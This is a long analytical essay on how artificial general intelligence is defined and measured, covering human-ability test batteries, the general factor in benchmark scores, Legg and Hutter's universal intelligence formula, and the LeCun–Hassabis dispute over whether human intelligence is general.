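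So far this is a plan for measuring AI. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It is also unclear which people an AI should be compared with, and how far behind them it must be to count as lagging. If scoring below the median on any one ability counts, most people would fail too. How many depends on how strongly human abilities are correlated.

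### The general factor in people and in AI

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the g factor in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the differences in scores in typical sets of tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity or only a statistical summary of many overlapping ones.

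For a rough estimate of how many people would pass, suppose that scores on each of the ten faculties follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. A single factor would then account for 55 percent of the variation in scores, which is within the usual range for people. About one person in 11 would beat the median on all ten faculties, compared with one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated.

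An AI that beats the median on everything would therefore be more evenly capable than about 90 percent of people. A lower bar, such as the 10th percentile on every faculty, would be a better test of whether an AI has a weakness that would be unusual in a person.

The g factor also explains why averages work fairly well for people. Someone with a high average is unlikely to score near zero on anything, so the average doesn't hide much. To find out whether AI scores behave similarly, Krakauer collected results for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test.

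AI appears to have a stronger general factor than people do, partly because later models were better at everything than early ones. For the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the differences in their scores. When Krakauer removed the overall trend over time, the figure fell to 77 percent. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66 percent. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" instead of intelligence, since it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

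Krakauer also divided the models by period and looked at four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of differences due to one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models improved more at difficult mathematics and science than at other tasks, so AI abilities began to diverge. This is plausible, but the "fall" in the title depends on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm it.

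Even a very strong general factor would not show that AI has an even profile. The five main benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, all of which a model can do in text. None tests hearing, vision or memory from one week to the next. Factor analysis also detects only differences between models. Memory storage, for example, has no effect on the general factor if every model scores zero for it. The method therefore misses weaknesses that all AI systems share, which someone looking for deficits would want to find.

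For the same reason, a high average is less informative about an AI than about a person. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be extremely rare in people.

### What a list of human abilities misses

Davis's warning that human tests take the basic features of human intelligence for granted also applies to the CHC theory. Psychologists discovered its categories by studying how people differ, so an ability that nearly all adults share equally would hardly show up. They don't need to test whether someone can keep working towards the same goal for a month, or will notice that they have already done a task.

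An AI could therefore score 100 and still lack something obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning only one point, half as much as calculus, and their example of a planning test is a 14-day trip to three cities. An AI could arrange that trip perfectly and still be unable to run a months-long project. Burnell and colleagues treat executive functions, which include planning, as a whole faculty, so under their minimum rule a serious weakness there would count against the AI however well it did elsewhere.

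Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply. They say that solving their examples, or even a whole dataset, doesn't necessarily mean an AI has mastered the task. If someone finds a planning problem that educated adults can solve and the AI can't, an evaluator could take away the point. So their test is partly an open search for deficits. But a weakness outside the ten domains would not lower the score, and they accept that their list is not exhaustive.

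The list could also be too demanding. Critics object that an AI might be as capable as a person while working differently, for example by keeping its memories in a separate database. Testers who switch off the database would then measure only part of the system. The critics also ask why a model gets credit when it writes out its reasoning before answering, which uses its strength in writing to support weaker logic, but not when it searches for facts.

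Hendrycks and colleagues object to search because it doesn't give an AI a lasting, private record of its own experiences, even though it can make up for unreliable recall. This is a good argument against treating an ordinary search engine as memory, but it is less persuasive against a database that stores and updates such a record. They also don't explain why written reasoning is different.

Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies increasingly sell models and tools as one product and outsiders often can't separate them. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Looking up a historical date also doesn't show that an AI remembers it. They recommend deciding which tools to allow for each test and giving people the same ones.

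They also expect some human faculties to matter less for machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. Their list describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, so a database could count as memory if it served the same purpose. This allows for differences in mechanism, but people still decide which abilities are on the list.

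Even an imperfect list of abilities is useful because it prevents a company from counting only those at which its model excels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that generative AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support that claim under a definition based only on task performance. It could not under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires full marks in every domain, so strong results elsewhere cannot make up for a zero in memory storage.

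## Measures of general intelligence that make no reference to humans

Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues all took their lists of abilities from research on people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without such a list. They identified what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common and turned it into a formula that applies to any machine, animal or person. The formula, called universal intelligence, measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and contains no human standard.

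### From a coin game to a formula

The agent is whatever someone wants to test, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter used rewards because a machine, like a dog, may not understand instructions.

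In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Chess, a puzzle or a job can also be described as a task in which an agent acts and receives rewards.

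Universal intelligence combines an agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and Σ_μ means adding up over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total can't exceed 1.
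- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they see Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, and without it Legg and Hutter's formula would need another source of weights.

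A complex environment can be easy. It could have thousands of intricate rules and still give full reward whatever the agent does.

For a toy calculation, suppose only three environments exist. One rewards the agent for pressing the left button. Another, which Legg and Hutter also use, rewards it for pressing a different button from last time. The third rewards it for holding a sensible conversation. If the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 4 and 12 bits long, their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/4,096. The three middle columns of the table give invented values for V.

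| Agent | Left button | Alternating buttons | Conversation | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that can only converse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Simple learner | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| Learner that remembers its last move | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1781 |
| Person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.1690 |

The person's score is 0.9/8 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/4,096. The learner with a memory beats the person because it is slightly quicker at the button games, even though it can't hold a conversation. Conversing perfectly would raise the person's score by only about 0.00002.

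### What the formula implies for people

A real conversation partner would take far more than 12 bits to describe, so its weight would be much smaller still. A system could therefore get a very high universal score and still lack abilities that every person has. As in any average, high scores in other environments can make up for a complete failure in one.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in environments of at most 100 bits, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. This is probably an overstatement. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but also allows up to twice as many environments, so the complex ones can together make up a meaningful share of the total weight. But no single complex environment affects the score much, and only a tiny minority of complex environments contain people with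 languages and customs.

People have no special place on this scale, and Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has since argued more bluntly that human intelligence is specialised.

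AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, uses AIXI as the end point of a continuum of machine intelligence.

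They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's design and training method, not with a finished model that has already learned from vast amounts of text. A more specialised system may do better than AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, but as the set becomes broader, AIXI eventually outperforms it if both have had the same training data. This gives "general" a meaning that doesn't depend on what people can do.

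### Why nobody can calculate the score

Like the program lengths in Chollet's formula, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, one must rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will ever finish running. Finding a program that produces the environment therefore only sets an upper limit on the environment's complexity.

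Legg and Hutter accept this because they were proposing a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks for patterns, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. Nobody can check for every pattern, but statisticians can check for many. Similarly, a tester could estimate an agent's universal intelligence from a sample of environments, using a computable measure of complexity in place of K.

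### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In the theory, the language corresponds to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits.

This is reassuring for many uses of K, but here K is in the exponent, so a translation program 100 bits long could change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion. In the toy example, suppose another machine has conversation built in, so that conversation takes 1 bit, while the button games take 8 and 9. The program that can only converse then comes first with 0.5000, the person scores 0.4553, and the learner with a memory drops from first place to third with 0.0056.

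Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for every agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

AIXI can also score near zero. Suppose that in some environment AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to full reward forever. There is a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

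Legg and Hutter had recognised in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. The later proofs don't refute this, because they use machines built to produce strange results. But they show that the measure needs a rule for which machines are acceptable, and nobody has found a good one.

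One attempt ranked machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal allows only machines with a short translation to and from some ordinary machine, but someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. This proposal also might not exclude the rigged machines, because Leike and Hutter's bounds imply that a machine that favours a simple behaviour, such as doing nothing, can itself have a short description.

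The formula therefore uses no human standards but still depends on arbitrary choices. Its ranking of two agents is most trustworthy when one does at least as well as the other in every environment, because then no choice of machine can reverse their order.

### No free lunch

Another objection is that general intelligence is impossible in principle. The no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, state that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. An algorithm that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

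Suppose a program sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-digit sequences. Two of them begin with 0, 0, 0, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, and the same is true of every other beginning. Every prediction rule is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16 sequences, so predicting that a pattern will continue works no better than predicting that it will break.

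The result depends on weighting all the sequences equally. If 0000 and 1111 were each four times as likely as any other sequence, then predicting that the last digit will repeat the third would succeed 64 percent of the time, and predicting the opposite would succeed 36 percent of the time. When every possibility is equally likely, the past contains no information about the future, so neither people nor machines could learn anything. In the real world, dropped objects fall and winter follows autumn, so some ways of learning work much better than others.

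Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their formula because it gives simple environments more weight. They allow that someone might prove a different limit on agents that real computers can run, but in 2007 they knew of none.

The theorems show that no learner can succeed without some assumption about the world, but that assumption can be very broad. For example, the assumption that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones helps with physics, grammar and chess, so a system that relies on it could still be general in a useful sense.

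### Tests that came out of the theory

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already designed a practical test on similar principles in 1998. In their C-test, the test-taker gives the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A sequence's difficulty is the length of the shortest program that generates it plus the logarithm of that program's running time, a sum that a computer can calculate. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never acts.

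In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test with interactive environments that become harder or easier depending on the agent's performance. A tester can stop the test at any time and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence. The estimate becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. In principle, the test is therefore suitable for very slow, very fast, very weak and very strong agents.

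Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, returned to sequences, this time with a language model as the reference machine, so a program is an instruction in ordinary English. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C and consists of the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. Its difficulty depends on how surprising a hint the model needs to continue it, plus the logarithm of the amount of text the model processes. The hint here might be "chemical elements".

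With this method, the test-setter starts from the answer, and so can set questions that no AI can yet solve and still estimate how hard they are. A small model, Qwen3-14B, certified 51 sequences, which Hernández-Orallo gave to 12 language models. The harder a sequence was on this scale, the less often the models solved it, with a correlation of −0.79. The estimated success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below one third at about 190 bits, and the hardest sequence was rated at 380 bits.

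Hernández-Orallo wanted to avoid calibrating difficulty on people, since such tests soon become too easy for AI. The calculation uses no human scores. Using a language model makes the choice of reference machine less arbitrary, but it does so by making the measure depend on human culture. The model learned from human writing, so "the kings and queens of England" takes few bits to describe, while an equally long list from another civilisation might take many more. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the bias towards English and Western culture and notes that one could use a different model.

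### Adapting with limited resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient" means the system has limited memory and time, must be open to new kinds of tasks, and has to work in real time. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) says that, on this view, one system is more general than another if it can adapt to a broader class of environments with realistic resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers Wang's definition among the closest to a consensus on how to define intelligence for both humans and non-humans.

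A gigantic table that lists the right response to every situation would score high on Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, which counts only how well an agent does and not how it does it, but Wang's definition would not count the table as intelligent, because it never has to adapt. Legg and Hutter reply that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources an agent uses. On their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

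The rat example is persuasive if intelligence means a level of ability. But real systems always have limited resources, and a system that has to learn from limited experience can't rely on a ready-made answer. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency reflects a similar concern. Wang's definition doesn't provide a number, so it can't determine which of two systems with different strengths is more general.

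Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's idea. He argues that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software alone, although what a program achieves also depends on its hardware and environment. Bennett compares whole systems instead. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This avoids weighting tasks but leaves many pairs of systems unranked, since each may do something the other can't.

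Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, so the threshold is again a human one. Such a system would have to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. If we can show that an AI is this adaptable only by showing that it can complete every task the scientist can, the definition is very close to the strict deficit-based one, with a scientist as the baseline.

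### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be general only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning the tasks it might face and how likely each one is. Majumdar's definition also requires a way of scoring performance and a budget for time, memory and other resources. Once these are fixed, an AGI has to meet nine requirements, such as succeeding at most tasks, learning new ones quickly and benefiting from earlier experience.

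Majumdar dismisses "human-level intelligence" as "a sociological comparison" because people vary so widely in ability, education and tools that the phrase has no definite reference point. Specifying a human baseline, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, largely solves this problem. Majumdar also argues that people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and are bad at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. This is a reason not to equate "human-level" with "general", but human performance can still be a precise standard.

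Majumdar concludes more from the theorems than they prove. The first is about an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. With suitable thresholds, the agent qualifies as AGI if only the first task counts and fails if only the second does. The result is correct, but nobody would test for generality with a single task.

Another theorem is supposed to show that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. The proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose an AGI may fail 5 percent of tasks and a system fails 1 percent. Replacing up to 4 percent of the tasks with ones it always fails can't push it over the limit. Only a system already close to the limit is as fragile as Majumdar suggests.

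Majumdar also claims that no system can be robust to every kind of disturbance. The proof counts any chance of failure as a breach of the guarantee, even though the guarantee permits some failures. The proof therefore works only if the guarantee permits none.

The last main result uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Majumdar infers that no procedure can reliably certify AGI, and that an AI can't certify itself. But Rice's theorem is about programs with no limits on running time, so it doesn't obviously cover Majumdar's agents, which have a fixed budget. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for all programs, so someone might still be able to prove that a particular system qualifies.

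Majumdar argues more convincingly that an average score has no meaning until someone specifies how much each task counts. But universal intelligence already specifies this, because its weights amount to a distribution that favours simple environments.

A definition can avoid the problem by not using averages. One of Majumdar's theorems states that a system's lowest possible average, over all ways of weighting a fixed set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. So a system that does well on every task has a high average under every distribution. Similarly, if an AI does at least as well as people on every task, its average is at least as high as theirs however the tasks are weighted. The strict deficit-based definition therefore needs a set of tasks but no distribution. Its reference to people is useful here because their scores provide a separate threshold for each task.

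### Whether people can be left out

A definition of general intelligence can depend on humans because their performance sets the standard, or because their interests determine which tasks count. It is fairly easy to avoid using human performance as the standard. A car's top speed in kilometres per hour doesn't refer to how fast anyone can run, although people measure it because they care about getting places. A test of breadth with a fixed pass mark, like the one System Z passed, doesn't refer to human scores either.

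Leaving human interests out of a measure is harder. Legg and Hutter's formula comes closest, but as a result it gives almost no weight to any particular thing people want done. Most computable environments have nothing to do with medicine, law or conversation, so an AI could be very good at them on average without being much use to anyone.

Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, so they also mention giving human concerns more weight instead. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as a human interest, which would make the measure less universal. It still wouldn't be a test of whether AI matches people, since an AI could be far better or far worse than people at those tasks.

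A scale that makes no reference to humans also doesn't show where AGI begins. Universal intelligence rises continuously from an agent that acts at random to AIXI, and no point in between separates general systems from the rest. Genewein and colleagues needed such a point to discuss what comes after AGI, so they defined AGI as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while keeping universal intelligence as the underlying scale.

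## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

If AGI begins at the level of the median human, the name fits only if people are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that they are. He has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every field. But in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, and that calling it "general" is a fallacy because human intelligence is "very specialized". Evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive.

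### Why people seem general to themselves

LeCun's simplest evidence is that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. People find chess and calculus hard, but neither is especially hard for a computer, and computers still struggle with physical tasks that a cat can do. LeCun thinks people assume that what is hard for them is hard in general.

LeCun gave a more detailed argument some years earlier in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Suppose someone cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random order that never changed. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun predicts the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring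 points in the world would now arrive far apart in the cortex.

He added a counting argument. If each fibre is either on or off, a million fibres can form 2^1,000,000 combinations. A detector answers yes or no to each combination, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible detectors. (With two fibres, there would be 4 combinations and 16 detectors.) Even if a brain's wiring took a million billion bits to describe, it could produce at most 2^(10^15) detectors. That is a tiny fraction of the total, because the exponent 10^15 has only 16 digits, while 2^1,000,000 has more than 300,000.

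LeCun says people don't notice how narrow their abilities are because they can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. In his example, physicists describe a container of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat nearly everything else about its molecules as heat. But the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people are not wired to perceive.

In a 2024 lecture at Columbia University, LeCun said of AGI, "I hate that term" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He proposed the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence" (AMI), which Meta had adopted. He said in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that his team pronounced it "ami", French for "friend". He now chairs the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

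AMI is a slightly different goal, though, because LeCun uses the term for the kind of intelligence found in animals and people, which need not be at the human level. An AI that understood the physical world and planned as well as a cat might count as AMI. He calls a system with all the capabilities of people "human-level AI". He also likes "artificial super intelligence", which he thinks assumes nothing about human intelligence, although "super" usually means "better than human".

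### Hassabis's reply

The argument became public in December 2025. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode released on 15 December, LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes much of Hassabis's post.

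Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means succeeding across all computable environments. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He described both human brains and the large AI models of the time as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

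Hassabis also used LeCun's chess example against him. He said that people may play chess imperfectly, but that it was amazing they had invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic, as Webull reported. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain can in theory perform any computation, but said that it is extremely inefficient at most of them. The following month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he and Hassabis largely agreed about the technology. According to Fortune (2026), both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called the AI of the time "nowhere near" it.

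Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues published a longer reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, in February 2026. They deny confusing the two ideas, since they think people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. They are also more skeptical than LeCun had been about the brain's theoretical powers, and say it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. But they think this hardly matters, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention.

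### What the two arguments prove

LeCun and his co-authors are right that being able to compute something in principle is not much of an achievement. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. People can follow any program with pencil and paper, but only very slowly. Someone who worked through one chess position per minute, without sleeping, would need 114 years to get through the 60 million positions that a chess program might examine before a single move.

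Hassabis was talking about learning, which is more than following instructions, but his claim is too strong if taken literally. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each next digit. Someone can defeat it by working out each prediction and writing the other digit. If the learner is a computer program, a second program can produce this sequence, so the sequence is computable. Yet the learner gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. The same would be true of a brain if it worked like a Turing machine.

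This failure is contrived, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from it that people are not general. LeCun's counting argument has the same weakness. Even with 300 fibres instead of a million, an arbitrary detector would take 2^300 bits to describe, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system could be general by this standard. LeCun accepts this, and says that "there can never be a completely general intelligence". His argument therefore shows only that no finite system can do everything, which Hassabis had already granted. Nearly all of the missing detectors would also respond to random lists of combinations, which nobody has any reason to detect.

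The scrambled optic nerve is better evidence of specialisation, because another system could plausibly cope with it. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a computer program could work out which fibres belonged together and reconstruct the picture. If LeCun's prediction is correct, the visual cortex lacks a useful and achievable ability. But nobody has done the experiment, and it would test only one part of the brain. A child with very poor sight could still learn mathematics, law and several languages through hearing and touch.

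LeCun's account of blind spots explains well why people would feel general even if they weren't. That makes the feeling poor evidence that they are general, but it doesn't show that they aren't. People have also discovered many of their own blind spots. They know that bats navigate by echoes and that gas molecules have positions nobody can see, and they have built sonar and worked out the statistics of gases. There may be other blind spots that nobody will ever discover, but an argument from unknown tasks can't establish how important those tasks are.

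The remaining question is how far human abilities extend, and Hassabis's best point here is his remark about invention. People prove theorems and design airliners, though hunting and gathering never required either, so they can evidently learn things far removed from what shaped their brains. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can't do such things at a high level. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is "not objectively good at chess" and only looks good compared with other people.

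But generality is about how many different things people can learn, not how well they play. Carlsen can also learn a new card game, which the gadget that beats him can't do. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one commenter wrote that people can learn "anything not everything". "Anything" is too strong, because no amount of practice would let someone multiply thousands of long numbers per second. But the same child could grow up to be a surgeon, a violinist or a plumber, and it seems reasonable to call that range of ability general. On this reading, generality is a matter of degree, and people have more of it than any other animal.

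### Writing, tools and institutions

Thousands of engineers designed the 747, relying on wind tunnels, technical drawings and centuries of written mathematics. If the aeroplane is evidence of generality, it is mostly evidence about organised humanity over many generations. It is weaker evidence about an individual brain, since a person with no education would be unlikely to invent even long division.

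Some critics go further and suggest that people have no general ability, only a huge collection of specialised skills that they copy from each other. Copying does explain a lot of what an educated adult can do. But somebody had to invent each skill, and learning so many takes an unusual kind of mind, since a cat that grows up in the same house as a child learns hardly any of them.

Whether tools count affects both sides of the dispute. If they do, the chess example fails, because a person with the $30 gadget can play as well as it does. If they don't, Hassabis can't use the 747 as evidence. He also can't compare brains to Turing machines, because a brain has limited storage and would need paper or some other device for extra memory.

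Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both sides the same tools, and doing so settles this for a comparison between one AI and one person. No person can build a 747 alone, so an AI's inability to do so isn't a deficit relative to any individual. The achievements of a whole civilisation would be a fair standard only for many AI systems working together over a long time.

### The case for specialised AI

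Goldfeder and colleagues think confusion about generality has damaged the field's goals. They distinguish two common claims: that an average educated person can do a wide range of things, and that humanity can produce a specialist in any task. They consider both circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it.

They also set three conditions for a useful definition of AGI. It should describe something possible, it should be consistent (so that anything it calls general really is general), and there should be a clear way to measure progress. They then list definitions that don't meet these conditions.

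| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Main fault | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: as versatile and proficient as an educated adult | Inconsistent | Human thinking is not general |
| Hassabis: can do almost any cognitive task that people can | Inconsistent | It covers only human tasks, and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Inconsistent | Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
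| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent; can't be assessed | It covers only some tasks, but the list to test keeps growing |
| Morris and colleagues: broad abilities at or above human level | Impossible | Finite resources can't support direct performance on so many tasks |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Impossible | It includes every computable environment |

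Their list includes OpenAI's definition twice, with a different fault each time, which is consistent with their note that some definitions have several faults. One of the entries attributes the definition to Morris and colleagues, who had only reviewed it.

The charge of inconsistency applies only if "general" has to mean "able to do everything". Calling the same standard "human-level AI" avoids the charge without changing what an AI has to do. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and argue that the name of a field's goal matters, because people who believe that humans are general may aim only to imitate them. This is a fair reason to change the name, but it doesn't show a flaw in the standard.

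Arguments that human intelligence is not general are less convincing as arguments that AGI is impossible. Morris and colleagues ask for human-level results on most cognitive tasks, and people collectively already achieve those results with finite brains. Legg and Hutter proposed a scale on which any agent gets a score, so no agent has to do well in every environment.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. They point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that problem. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

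But tasks overlap, so a system that has learned algebra needs less effort to learn physics or accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete. They also allow that a single AI could match the specialists if it had specialised parts. Such a system would still be general, judged by what it can do.

They draw some of their support from biology, where an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best in any of them. An older blog post, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that such trade-offs in evolved brains don't limit artificial superintelligence. For example, the skull limits the size of a brain, but a company can add more computers. The extra hardware can make trade-offs much less important, though it doesn't eliminate them.

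### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to do useful tasks that people can't. It wouldn't need all these skills at the start. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast it learns new ones, to avoid testing an endless list of abilities.

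They say Chollet's definition is the closest existing one to theirs, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence. This is awkward because their own goal is to exceed humans, which makes human performance the threshold. They also leave "useful" undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possible standards, so human interests will probably decide which other tasks count.

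The definition also doesn't specify which humans an SAI has to beat. If they include the best specialists, an SAI would have to be able to surpass the leading expert in every field, which is more than most definitions of AGI demand. Speed of learning is easy to measure on one task, but the definition requires success on *any* human task, so evaluators would face the same growing list of tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise in OpenAI's definition.

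Speed alone isn't enough to rank two systems either, so Chollet's formula also includes difficulty and prior knowledge. Suppose one AI learns ten card games in an hour each, while another takes a week each to learn Finnish, bookkeeping and welding. The second is slower but has learned harder and more varied skills. Evaluators would also have to decide whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing costs.

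One commenter on LessWrong found it odd that LeCun denies there is such a thing as AGI while expecting machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, since most people would call that AGI. The same objection applies to SAI. A system that could learn any human job better than a human would be general in the ordinary sense, even if its owners then trained separate copies for different jobs. Hassabis also used "general" to describe what a system can learn, so Goldfeder and colleagues keep much of his idea even though they reject the word.

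## What an AI is like when its last clear deficit disappears

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can surpass people at every human task. A deficit-based definition sets a lower standard, since the AI only has to avoid falling clearly behind. But an AI that met this standard would probably surpass people at many tasks, because its stronger abilities would have kept improving while its weakest one caught up.

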